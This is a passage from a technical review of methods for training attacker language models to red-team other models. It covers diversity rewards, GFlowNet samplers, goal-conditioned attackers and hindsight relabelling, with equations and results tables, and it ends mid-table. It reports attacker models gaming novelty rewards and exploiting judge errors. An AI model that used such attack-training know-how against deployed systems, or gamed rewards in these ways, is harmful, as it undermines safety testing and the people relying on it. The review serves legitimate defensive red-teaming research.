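The embedding term has the same weakness as mean pairwise distance, and it gets worse as the history grows. Suppose the history contains 10,000 test cases and a new question has an average similarity of 0.1 to them, for a reward of −0.1. If the attacker writes an exact copy of that question, the reward falls only to −0.1001. After 1,000 copies, it is still −0.18. By contrast, the distance to the nearest earlier test case drops to zero at the first copy.

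Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, prove the general result. If a test case is almost identical to the previous one and the history contains $t$ test cases, the change in reward $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\frac{\varepsilon - 2}{t+1} \le \Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{t+1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the small distance between the two. Both limits approach zero as $t$ grows. An attacker that finds one unusual prompt can therefore repeat it at almost no cost. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the embeddings from curiosity-driven runs, the test cases mostly stretched out in one direction.

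The Self-BLEU term doesn't have this problem, because it checks for matching word sequences anywhere in the history, and one earlier copy of a test case is enough to match all its sequences. But after 100,000 test cases, most of the common phrases will have appeared somewhere, so odd wording could get a higher reward than an ordinary question on a new topic.

DiveR-CT, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, averages the similarity over only the 16 nearest earlier test cases:

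$$B_{\text{near}}(x) = -\frac{1}{16} \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{N}_{16}(x)} \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x')).$$

If a prompt's 16 nearest neighbours all have a similarity of 0.4 to it, the reward is −0.4. One exact copy of the prompt lowers the reward to −0.44, and after 16 copies it reaches −1, the worst possible value, so the attacker has to try a different prompt.

### Success as a constraint

DiveR-CT also changes how the attacker earns credit for success. With curiosity-driven training, raising the judge's score from 0.83 to 0.96 always adds to the reward. Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference means little to a tester, especially as judges make mistakes, and that chasing it narrows the search. They ask only that the average score reach a threshold $d$:

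$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[N(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \ge d.$$

Here $N(x)$ combines the novelty terms, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. To train the attacker, they turn the constraint into a term with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[N(x)] + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - d\right).$$

$\lambda$ rises when the average score is below $d$, which makes success count for more, and falls when the score is above $d$, which lets the attacker concentrate on novelty. The method handles gibberish in the same way, with a second threshold. In the soup example, an attacker that asked only for recipes would have an average score below $d$, and $\lambda$ would rise until the airline's rules were worth asking about again. The attacker could still ask for some recipes because the threshold applies to the average score, not to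 each test case.

$\lambda$ and the success rate swung up and down during training. Zhao and colleagues think this helped, because the attacker could abandon one group of attacks while the constraint was loose and find another when it tightened.

The attacker and target started as the same instruction-following GPT-2, and each run produced 512,000 test cases. To make the comparison fair, the weight on the judge's score in curiosity-driven training was adjusted until its success rates roughly matched those of DiveR-CT. The table gives averages over three seeds, with diversity computed only on successful test cases and Vendi scores rescaled.

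| Method | Success rate | One minus Self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success and KL penalty only | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, judge weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, judge weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
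| Curiosity, judge weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The attackers in the top two rows differ only in their reward, so comparing them comes close to the test missing from Tava's work. Success fell by less than two percentage points, while mean distance rose more than elevenfold. This is good evidence that a success-only reward caused much of the repetition, at least in a model as small as GPT-2.

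DiveR-CT has a smaller but consistent advantage over curiosity-driven training, with Vendi scores 45% to 54% higher at similar success rates. The ablations suggest that the constraint contributed more than the nearest-neighbour reward. At a success rate of about 69%, curiosity-driven training scored 0.084 and DiveR-CT scored 0.123, while a version with the constraint but the old average over the whole history scored 0.117. At a success rate of about 48%, the two methods scored 0.083 and 0.128, and adding the nearest-neighbour reward to curiosity-driven training raised its score only to 0.102. Many of the standard errors are around 0.01, so these differences are imprecise.

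The diversity scores again use the same encoder as the reward, so evidence from outside the training loop matters more. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the target to refuse each method's attacks, then tested each copy on three separate sets of attacks. Training on DiveR-CT's attacks produced the most robust target, followed by training on curiosity-driven attacks and then on the success-only attacker's. They also rescored the attacks with a second classifier. DiveR-CT's success rate fell less than the others', which suggests that it relied less on quirks of the original classifier. This result is harder to interpret because the main text and the appendix name different second classifiers.

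### New wording is cheaper than a new failure

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning so that novelty does not dominate, and that the right values may depend on the model and task. Zhao and colleagues encountered this problem twice. Swapping the nearest-neighbour term into curiosity-driven training without changing the weights cut the success rate from 69% to 48%. When they tested two more robust targets from Meta's Llama family, curiosity-driven training with its default weights succeeded much less often, while DiveR-CT with a threshold of 0.6 maintained its success rate.

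Attackers can also earn novelty rewards without finding new failures. *PIPETTE* cites an earlier prompt-injection attacker, RL-Hammer, whose developers tried rewards for both differences in wording and embedding distance. The attacker earned them by changing capitalization, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text at the beginning, while keeping the same strategy. Gibberish detectors won't catch irrelevant text if it is fluent.

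To reward new strategies instead, *PIPETTE* has a language model describe how each successful attack works, and builds its dictionary of known strategies from the descriptions. A score $E$ between 0 and 1 measures how fully the dictionary explains a new attack, and the novelty reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{success}] \times (1 - E).$$

The researchers then checked how well each attacker's discoveries explained a set of attacks from other sources. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 when it trained against one target and 0.35 against another, while *PIPETTE* later reached about 0.60 and 0.77. *PIPETTE* has an advantage because it trains on the same kind of score, but it did not generate the attacks used in this test.

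Multiplying the novelty reward by success also means that the soup recipe gets no reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) trains models to solve problems and likewise gives its diversity reward only for correct answers, because that reward is much easier to get than a correct answer. It also caps the size of the reward.

The drawback is that an attacker gets no novelty reward before its first success, when it most needs to explore. During its warm-up phase, *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) uses a weaker condition that only requires a prompt to pursue its assigned goal, whether or not it works. It ranks the prompts in each group by how different they are and rewards those that meet the condition according to their rank. The attacker can therefore be rewarded for exploring before its first success.

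Adding a diversity reward can also destabilise training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that it improved some attackers but made others collapse.

### Novelty first, toxicity second

Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, separate the two aims into stages. In the first, the attacker trains only for novelty and a small entropy bonus, and another model paraphrases its best prompts. The second stage adds the judge's toxicity score while keeping some reward for novelty. A KL penalty holds the attacker close to its first-stage policy at the start and then gradually weakens, while the level of toxicity needed for a high reward rises. To choose the final version, Lee and Lee use the harmonic mean of diversity $D$ and toxicity $T$,

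$$\text{HM} = \frac{2DT}{D + T},$$

which is low whenever either of them is low. An attacker with $D = 0.9$ and $T = 0.1$ gets 0.18, although its ordinary average is 0.5.

The attacker and target were both versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table includes CALM, a 2025 successor to curiosity-driven red-teaming that rewards token-level novelty. In the harmonic mean here, diversity is one minus Self-BLEU.

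| Method | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Toxicity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | 0.466 | 0.158 | 0.244 |
| CALM | 0.232 | 0.610 | 0.680 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.030 | 0.651 | 0.779 |

Three annotators also rated 20 responses per method, drawn from that method's 30 most harmful. The average harmfulness was 0.85 for ToxiPrompt, 0.52 for CALM and 0.33 for curiosity-driven training, with moderate agreement between annotators. ToxiPrompt also kept more of its toxicity than CALM when Lee and Lee tried the attacks on models from two other families.

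The toxicity results are more convincing than the diversity results. Self-BLEU and the paper's other diversity score both measure wording, which paraphrasing changes. The attacker also starts from prompts in a large collection of human-written attacks, which may account for some of the variety. ToxiPrompt measures novelty only within each batch, so it does not compare prompts with those from earlier batches. Lee and Lee cite DiveR-CT but did not test it, so there is no direct evidence on whether two stages work better than a constraint. Fixed weights may partly explain the poor result for curiosity-driven training, given Zhao and colleagues' results after moving to more robust targets.

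An attacker can also use its history without a novelty reward. *SIRAJ* (2025), which tests AI agents that use software tools, includes earlier test cases in the attacker's prompt. This raised the average number of distinct tool-call sequences per agent and risk type from 18.3 to 28.4. But it doesn't work for every attacker. When Beutel and colleagues prompted attackers for diversity over several steps, those not trained for it did not benefit.

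## Can an attacker learn to sample every attack in proportion to its success?

A novelty reward gives the attacker a second goal to balance against success. Another approach has the attacker write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. Suppose three prompts have rewards of 8, 1 and 1. An attacker that maximises reward always writes the first, while a *proportional sampler* writes them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, so it continues to produce the weaker attacks.

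Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, show the difference with a harmless task. They asked a language model with 6 billion parameters for a random whole number between 0 and 100, and it strongly favoured some numbers. Reinforcement learning with the same reward for every valid number taught the model to give valid numbers but, as expected, left the distribution badly skewed. Training the model to match an even distribution reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the even one from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

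The method uses *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, which researchers had earlier used to design molecules. The name comes from picturing probability as water flowing through pipes from an empty object, through partly built ones, to finished ones. Training adjusts the flow until each finished object receives an amount equal to its reward. Text is an easy case because prompts are built by adding one token at a time, so there is only one route to each prompt.

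### The distribution to match

The tester gives every possible prompt a positive weight $w(x)$, and the attacker should write it with probability

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{w(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} w(x').$$

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, build the weight from the judge's score and the prompt's fluency:

$$w(x) = s(x)^{1/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

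Here $s(x)$ is the geometric mean of the judge's scores for several responses to the prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the prompt's probability under the reference model. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how sharply the weight rises with the score and with the fluency of the text.

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the optimal KL-penalized policy derived earlier for an attacker whose reward is $\log s(x)$. It is only loosely "in proportion to success", because Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which raises the judge's score to the tenth power. Suppose the judge scores the airline bot's answers at 0.6 for the bereavement question and 0.3 for each of the other three, and all four questions are equally fluent. At $\beta = 1$, a perfect sampler samples the bereavement question 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it samples the bereavement question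 99.7% of the time.

The geometric mean also reduces the weight of unreliable attacks. If the judge scores all five responses to a prompt at 0.99, that prompt gets about 10,000 times the weight of a prompt with four responses at 0.99 and one at 0.01.

Fluency can matter even more. Lee and colleagues list three grammatical prompts with nearly equal judge scores but log-probabilities of −83, −88 and −26 under the reference model. By their formula, a perfect sampler would generate the third more than $10^{24}$ times as often as either of the others. Much of that gap is probably due to differences in length, since every extra token lowers a text's probability.

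### Trajectory balance

Nobody can compute $Z$, because it is a sum over every possible prompt. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, deal with this by learning an estimate $\hat{Z}$ along with the attacker. For text, their loss is

$$L(x) = \left(\log \hat{Z} + \log \pi(x) - \log w(x)\right)^2,$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the attacker's current probability of writing the whole prompt. The "trajectory" is the sequence of tokens. If the loss is zero for every possible prompt, then $\pi(x) = w(x)/\hat{Z}$ everywhere. Since probabilities add up to 1, $\hat{Z}$ must equal $Z$, and the attacker samples in exact proportion to the weights.

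Suppose the weights are again 8, 1 and 1, $\hat{Z}$ is at its correct value of 10, and the attacker has drifted to probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%. The loss is $(\log(9.8/8))^2$, or 0.04, on the first prompt and $(\log(0.1/1))^2$, or 5.3, on each of the others. The logarithm is negative for those other two prompts, so training on either one raises its probability.

### Why the training route matters

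Changing the loss may not help if the ideal attacker has the same form as under a KL penalty. For example, *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) proves that when the training data come from the current policy, trajectory balance gives the same average update, up to a constant factor, as minimising $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also minimises.

In the example above, the attacker writes each neglected prompt only once in a hundred attempts, so training on new samples would rarely correct the imbalance. The advantage of trajectory balance is that it can learn from prompts from any source, including a *replay buffer* (a store of earlier prompts and their scores) or a version of the attacker running at a higher temperature. Minimising the KL divergence directly on such data requires reweighting each prompt by the ratio of its probabilities under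 the current attacker and the policy that generated it. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) notes that this reweighting usually makes the updates very noisy, and that trajectory balance doesn't need it.

### Collecting attacks, then refitting

Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 as the attacker and first fine-tuned it on 3,003 harmful requests from two public collections. During the GFlowNet stage, about half of each training batch came from a replay buffer. The attacker generated the rest, sometimes at its normal temperature and sometimes at a random one between 0.5 and 2. The target answered each new prompt five times because its responses vary, which would make a single score noisy.

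This stage worked well against GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b, which had little or no safety training. The success rate dropped sharply against three safety-trained models, Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues suspect that successes were too rare to give a steady signal. When they varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, the attacker either succeeded often with similar prompts or wrote varied prompts that seldom worked. Changing $\gamma$ doesn't easily fix this, since too much weight on fluency produces harmless text and too little allows odd text.

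To solve this, they use the GFlowNet stage to collect attacks, keeping every prompt from training with a judge score above about 0.7 and a log-probability above −100. They then return to the initial attacker and train it to imitate the stored prompts, weighting them equally. A prompt that barely passes the thresholds now counts as much as the best one, so the final attacker no longer samples in proportion to $w(x)$. This *refitting* stage made the results much less sensitive to $\beta$.

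Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the GFlowNet stage collected 9,021 prompts. After refitting, the attacker succeeded 62.7% of the time, with a mean embedding distance of 0.68. Lee and colleagues also tried to collect prompts with curiosity-driven training but got none, so they had nothing to refit on.

Lee and colleagues also compared the method with fine-tuning alone, few-shot prompting, and reinforcement learning for success with a KL penalty. Only the two-stage attacker combined a high success rate with varied prompts on the safety-trained targets. Curiosity-driven training might have done better with different weights, though, since it is sensitive to them on robust targets. The comparison did not include DiveR-CT.

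### Transfer to other models

Lee and colleagues trained each attacker against Gemma-2b-it, then tried 1,024 of its prompts on ten other models to see whether the attacks still worked. The table shows the success rates for four of these models.

| Method | Gemma-2b-it (training target) | Llama-2-70b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Gemma-7b-it | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 18.3% | 7.7% | 20.3% | 24.9% | 25.5% |
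| Success and KL penalty only | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet stage only | 11.6% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 14.7% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet and refitting | 85.2% | 22.9% | 52.0% | 67.8% | 66.6% |

The attacker trained only for success wrote almost identical prompts, which worked on Mistral but none of the other nine models. The two-stage attacker did best on those nine. An attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat also succeeded with 65% of its prompts against GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

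The GFlowNet stage alone did worse than few-shot prompting on three of the four models in the table, even though few-shot prompting needs no training against a target. Proportional sampling was useful here mainly for the prompts it collected during training.

### Safety tuning

In the next experiment, Lee and colleagues made six copies of Gemma-2b-it and trained each to refuse 1,024 prompts from a different method. Then they tested every method's attacks on every copy.

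The two-stage attacker still succeeded 81% to 92% of the time against the five copies trained on other methods' prompts, but 3.8% of the time against the copy trained on the attacker's own prompts. That copy also resisted the other attacks better. Few-shot prompts succeeded 1.7% of the time against it, compared with 15% to 19% against most of the other copies, and attacks from the GFlowNet stage succeeded 0.7% of the time, compared with about 11% to 12%. Scores on six general benchmarks barely changed, but none of them measures whether the model now refuses harmless requests.

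Lee and colleagues conclude that their prompts make a model robust to other reinforcement learning attackers, but the evidence is thin. Attacks from curiosity-driven training and from the success-only attacker never succeeded against any of the six copies, so we can't tell from them which copy was safest. The few-shot prompts and the GFlowNet attackers also drew on the same two collections of harmful requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

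The judge's accuracy also limits the method, because an attacker that learns to match the judge's scores also learns to exploit its mistakes. When Lee and colleagues replaced the judge for Llama-2-7b-chat with a hate-speech classifier, the attacker learned to write prompts that the model refused. In four examples where the model plainly refused, the classifier scored the exchange between 0.72 and 0.96, while a judge designed for conversations gave at most 0.02.

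### Compute cost

Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the GFlowNet stage took about 42 hours and refitting took two. Curiosity-driven training took 103 hours and success-only training took 127. The replay buffer probably accounts for part of the time saved, since stored prompts need no new responses from the target. The published settings still imply about 1.6 million responses from the target. Adapting the attacker to a new target takes less work, because the tester can rescore the stored prompts on that target and repeat only the refitting.

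Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, shortened the GFlowNet stage by generating prompts on several GPUs while another trained the attacker. With a 1-billion-parameter attacker and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target, the stage took 5.7 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 37.4 hours on one. Total GPU time rose by about a fifth, and the success rate and diversity stayed about the same. With GPT-2 as both attacker and target, using four GPUs cut the time from 11.9 hours to 1.7, but diversity, measured by mean embedding distance, fell from 0.65 to 0.42. Using 64 GPUs raised it only to 0.49.

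### Is the loss at fault, or the weights?

Mean embedding distance can hide clusters, so the diversity results need another check. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) retested the GFlowNet stage without refitting, using small Qwen models as both attacker and target, and counted clusters of similar successful attacks among 1,024 prompts. The GFlowNet attacker succeeded 94% of the time, but its successes formed only about 18 clusters. Reinforcement learning for success still produced fewer, with three, as did curiosity-driven training, with four.

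They put part of the blame on $\hat{Z}$, which is hard to estimate. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, likewise found that a learned estimate acted mostly as noise, and that an earlier GFlowNet-style method using one failed to converge on red-teaming. Kwon and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing prompts in pairs:

$$L(x_1, x_2) = \left(\log \frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log \frac{w(x_1)}{w(x_2)}\right)^2.$$

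If two prompts have weights of 8 and 1, the attacker should write the first eight times as often as the second, whatever $Z$ is. The method also skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise. It replaces the reference model's probability in the weight with a cut-off that gives no reward to a prompt whose least likely tokens are too improbable.

The full method found 134 clusters with a 93% success rate. The next table gives the number of clusters for each combination of loss and fluency rule, to separate their effects.

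| Fluency rule | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by the reference model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Cut-off on the whole prompt's log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Cut-off on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Changing only the fluency rule raised the count from 14 to 67, while changing only the loss raised it to 20. Changing both raised it to 108. Much of the narrowness therefore came from the distribution the attacker was trying to match. Without a fluency rule, both versions ended up producing gibberish.

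Kwon and colleagues did not compare their method with refitting, which also removes most of the fluency weighting by treating every prompt above the threshold the same, so it is unclear how much their changes would add to the full two-stage method.

### English and Turkish

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, tried the two-stage method on newer models and in a second language. Their attacker was Qwen3-1.7B and their main target was Gemma3-4B. For the initial fine-tuning, they removed near-duplicates from Lee and colleagues' dataset, added 600 examples of their own, and translated the combined dataset into Turkish.

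In one comparison, the success rate rose from 8% after fine-tuning alone to 79% after the GFlowNet and refitting stages. The prompts also became more varied, with their average similarity falling from 0.62 to 0.54. This suggests the two-stage method also works on a more recent target, but the study doesn't separate the effects of the two stages or compare the method with any other exploration method.

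The Turkish attacker succeeded more often than the English one, but its prompts were more alike. When Ozcam and colleagues tried both on the larger Gemma3-12B, the English attacks kept their high success rate, but the Turkish ones lost much of theirs. They attribute the loss to the Turkish prompts being less varied. That fits Lee and colleagues' transfer results, but the larger model might instead be better at recognising harmful requests in Turkish.

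Training with Llama Guard as the judge instead of Qwen3Guard made the attacks more successful but less varied in Turkish, and less successful but more varied in English.

### Attacks the sampler never reaches

Even a perfect proportional sampler can neglect a kind of failure, because it weights individual prompts. An attack with many rewordings gets a large share of the samples and leaves few for other attacks, as also happens with policy entropy.

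A real attacker can also miss an attack completely without the loss showing it. Suppose the weights are 8, 1 and 1 again, but the attacker has never written the third prompt and writes the first two with probabilities 8/9 and 1/9. If $\hat{Z}$ has settled at 9, the loss on both prompts is zero. The correct value is 10, but nothing in the training data shows that. A replay buffer doesn't help, because it holds only prompts the attacker has already written. A higher temperature may help if the missing prompt resembles the others.

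Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, state formally that the loss has the right minimum as long as the training samples cover everything the attacker should write. They also point out that trajectory balance is related to the KL divergence and inherits its tendency to settle on a few kinds of output. An attacker that omits a family of attacks making up 1% of the target distribution, but otherwise matches it perfectly, has a divergence of only 0.01. They derive other losses that penalise omissions more heavily. Models trained with these losses found more of the high-reward regions in a synthetic grid, but the losses still require training samples with the same coverage.

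Training the attacker more on prompts where its loss is high has helped only a little so far. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (2024) adds a second network that looks for such prompts, and reports a slight improvement on the GPT-2 task. *Active Attacks* found that GFlowNet attackers with a replay buffer still favoured kinds of failure that were easy to trigger. Its sample prompts from one such attacker all concern privacy.

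## How does a goal-conditioned attacker work?

The tester gives a *goal-conditioned attacker* a particular failure to cause and rewards it only if the target fails in that way. One good trick won't earn a reward for every goal, so the tester can control how widely the attacker searches by choosing the goals. This works only if the reward depends on the goal. In one well-known experiment, only half of the success score depended on the goal, and the attacker learned to ignore most of its goals.

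### One attacker, many goals

Most reinforcement learning trains a policy for a single task. *Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning*, which *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces back to work by Kaelbling in 1993, trains one policy for many tasks by including the goal in its input. In red-teaming, the tester draws a goal $g$ from a distribution $p(g)$ and writes it into the attacker's instructions. The judge scores the target's response $y$ against that goal, and training maximises

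$$\mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g)} \left[ R(y, g) \right].$$

The airline's bot invents a rule for 60% of bereavement questions and for 30% of questions on each of three other topics. With an ordinary reward, the attacker does best by always asking about bereavement, which earns 0.6 on average. If each topic is instead the goal a quarter of the time, and only successes on the goal topic count, always asking about bereavement earns 0.15, while asking about the goal topic earns 0.375. An attacker that asks about the goal topic gets 40% of its successes on bereavement and 20% on each of the other topics, or about 3.8 effective topics out of four.

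The attacker can still ask the same question every time it is given the same goal. Getting varied questions for one goal requires an additional mechanism, such as a novelty reward.

Training on many goals can also make each one easier to learn. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found this with a simulated robot arm in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, and they suggest training on several goals even when only one matters. If the goals are written in ordinary language, the tester can also try goals the attacker wasn't trained on.

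The judge has a harder job, because it must decide whether the target failed in the requested way. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) gives a made-up example in which the goal is to get a cake recipe and the response reveals someone's phone number instead. The leak may be serious, but it isn't the requested failure. If the judge gives credit for it anyway, the attacker can go back to using one trick for every goal.

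Liu and colleagues' attacker writes twelve attacks for each of four goals per round. Training compares each attack only with others for the same goal, so easy goals don't dominate hard ones. Judges for specific policies are instructed not to give credit when the target broke a different rule. Even so, when Liu and colleagues reviewed a set of doubtful successes by hand, they confirmed that a strong language model had credited violations of the requested policy that hadn't happened. Because the set included only doubtful cases, it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

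### Learning from a missed goal

A narrow goal makes success rarer, and an attacker that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight relabelling* lets it learn from failed attempts by storing each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal that the attempt did reach. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain it with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it shows how to hit that spot.

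Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a puzzle in which an agent flips one bit of a string at a time to reach a random target string. The agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the target. Without relabelling, a standard algorithm solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible states. With relabelling, it solved strings of up to 50 bits, which have about $10^{15}$. They argue that exploration bonuses would not have helped, because the agent already visited varied states and there were too many to search.

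Relabelling requires a training algorithm that can learn from attempts made for a different goal, which trajectory balance can do. It also requires a way to work out which goal an attempt reached. The robot arm's goals were positions, so the goal an attempt reached was the object's final position.

When goals are written in words, relabeling a failed attempt requires a description of what it achieved. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains robots to follow natural-language instructions, uses one model query to infer which instruction a failed attempt satisfied and a second to check the answer, with "unsure" as a possible result. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels failed runs by software agents. It accepts a new goal only if the record supports every factual claim in the goal and two model judges both give a confident verdict that the run achieved it.

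*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) creates a new goal by shortening the original one. When a language model's answer meets only some of the constraints in an instruction, the method deletes the unmet ones and trains on the answer paired with the shortened instruction. In the airline example, an attack meant to make the bot promise a refund and name a deadline might get only the promise. With the deadline deleted from the goal, the attack would still be a good example of how to get a promise.

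### Relabelling in red-teaming

No red-teaming paper appears to use hindsight relabelling by name, but two of the attackers described earlier do much the same thing.

In their supervised stage, Li and colleagues treat whatever the target said as the goal, so every prompt automatically counts as a success. But they do this only once, before reinforcement learning, and the ordinary prompts used in the supervised stage seldom lead to harmful responses.

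*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* comes closer, because it relabels throughout training. Each goal combines one of 14 categories of harm, $c$, with one of 11 styles of attack, $s$, for 154 goals in total. The reward is

$$R(x, c, s) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[ p(c \mid x, y) \; p(s \mid x) \; r(x, y) \right],$$

where $r$ is the judge's score for how unsafe the response is, and the other two factors are the probabilities that the attack belongs to the requested category and style.

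Suppose the attacker is asked for a privacy failure through slang, and the target replies with something hateful. The judge scores the response at 0.9, the style at 0.8 and the privacy category at 0.1, and the reward is the product of these scores, 0.072. The method then relabels the attack with the highest-scoring category and style. If the hate category scores 0.8, the same attack earns a reward of 0.576 when the attacker later trains on it as an example of hate through slang.

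The first stage of training also uses relabelling. The researchers run existing attacks on the target, label each with the category and style it actually produced, and fine-tune the attacker to write that attack when given that label. The table shows the share of the 154 combinations for which each method produced at least one prompt.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
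| Fine-tuning without goals | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning with relabelled goals | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| GFlowNet without goals | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Full method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence because they differ only in the goals. Adding goals raised the share by 9 to 15 percentage points, enough to match or beat a GFlowNet attacker without reinforcement learning. The full method also uses four specialised attackers and a new replay buffer, and no experiment removes only relabelling.

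A combination counts as covered even if its best prompt barely works. But on Llama, the average judge score in covered combinations was about 0.7 for both the full method and the GFlowNet, so the extra combinations didn't lower the average much.

Relabelling is less useful here than in robotics. A puck that misses its target still ends up somewhere, and that position can be relabelled as the goal, but a refused attack produces no failure to relabel. Relabelling can therefore help only when the attacker causes a failure other than the one it was aiming for. This is compatible with the bank's rule of giving no credit for the wrong failure, as long as the attack earns credit only under the new goal.

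### A separate grading question for each goal

Beutel and colleagues split red-teaming into two steps. A language model first writes many varied goals, which don't need to work as attacks. The second step uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve those goals.

Some goals come from showing a model a few examples and asking for 200 more. Others come from existing conversations in which people tried to get unsafe responses, with a model describing what each person wanted. Each goal has its own yes-or-no question, which a grading model answers about the target's response. If the goal is to make the target recommend exercise, the question is whether the response urges daily exercise. The questions are deliberately narrow, because a question about crime in general would give credit for any crime, not just the one in the goal.

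The reward combines four scores. The *success score* starts with the probability that the grading model assigns to "yes". In the experiment on unsafe responses, the researchers average it with the score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier for unsafe text:

$$R_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{goal}} + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{moderation}}.$$

The *example score* keeps the attack close to a simple example attack written for the goal. The examples seldom work, but they are as varied as the goals, so an attacker that used one prompt for everything would be far from most of them. If $s$ is the cosine similarity between the attack and the example, the score is

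$$R_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(s - 0.75)}}.$$

A similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.82, and a similarity of 0.6 gives 0.18.

### Rewarding a change of style

The third score is for diversity. During training the attacker makes five attempts at each goal. After each one, it learns whether the attempt succeeded and whether it was too similar to earlier ones. From the second attempt onwards, the diversity score depends on the distance to the closest earlier attempt:

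$$d_T = 1 - \max_{t < T} \text{sim}\left(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t), \phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\right).$$

Here $\phi_{\text{style}}$ is an embedding with the goal removed. The researchers wanted to reward new tactics, and an ordinary embedding would also reward a change of subject. To remove the goal, they collect the embeddings of all the example attacks in the training batch and find a set of directions $Q$ that spans them. They then subtract the part of each attack's embedding that lies along those directions:

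$$\phi_{\text{style}}(x) = \phi(x) - \phi(x)P, \qquad P = Q(Q^\top Q)^{-1}Q^\top.$$

Suppose an embedding has three numbers, the first representing the goal and the other two representing style. Two attacks on the same goal have embeddings of (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.44). Their similarity is about 0.81 because they share a goal. Removing the first number reduces the similarity to 0, so the attacker gets full credit for changing its style.

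Real embeddings don't separate goal from style so neatly. The directions come from complete example attacks, which have their own style, so the subtraction may remove some style along with the goal.

The memory also covers only the current sequence of attempts, so an attacker could use the same five tactics for every goal and still score well. The method then rescales each distance relative to the batch average, which means an average attempt scores 0.5 even if all the attacks in the batch have become more alike.

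### Why the scores are multiplied

The last score is a length penalty, which takes away about half of the reward for the longest attacks. The researchers added it because the attacker had learned to make its attacks look more diverse by adding arbitrary text, and because they thought real users were more likely to write short attacks.

The total is the product of the four scores:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

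The example score applies only to the first attempt and the diversity score only to later ones. When a score doesn't apply, a constant replaces it.

Multiplying stops the attacker from making up for a bad score with a good one. Consider three later attempts on the airline's bot:

| Attempt | Success | Diversity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a question that worked | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
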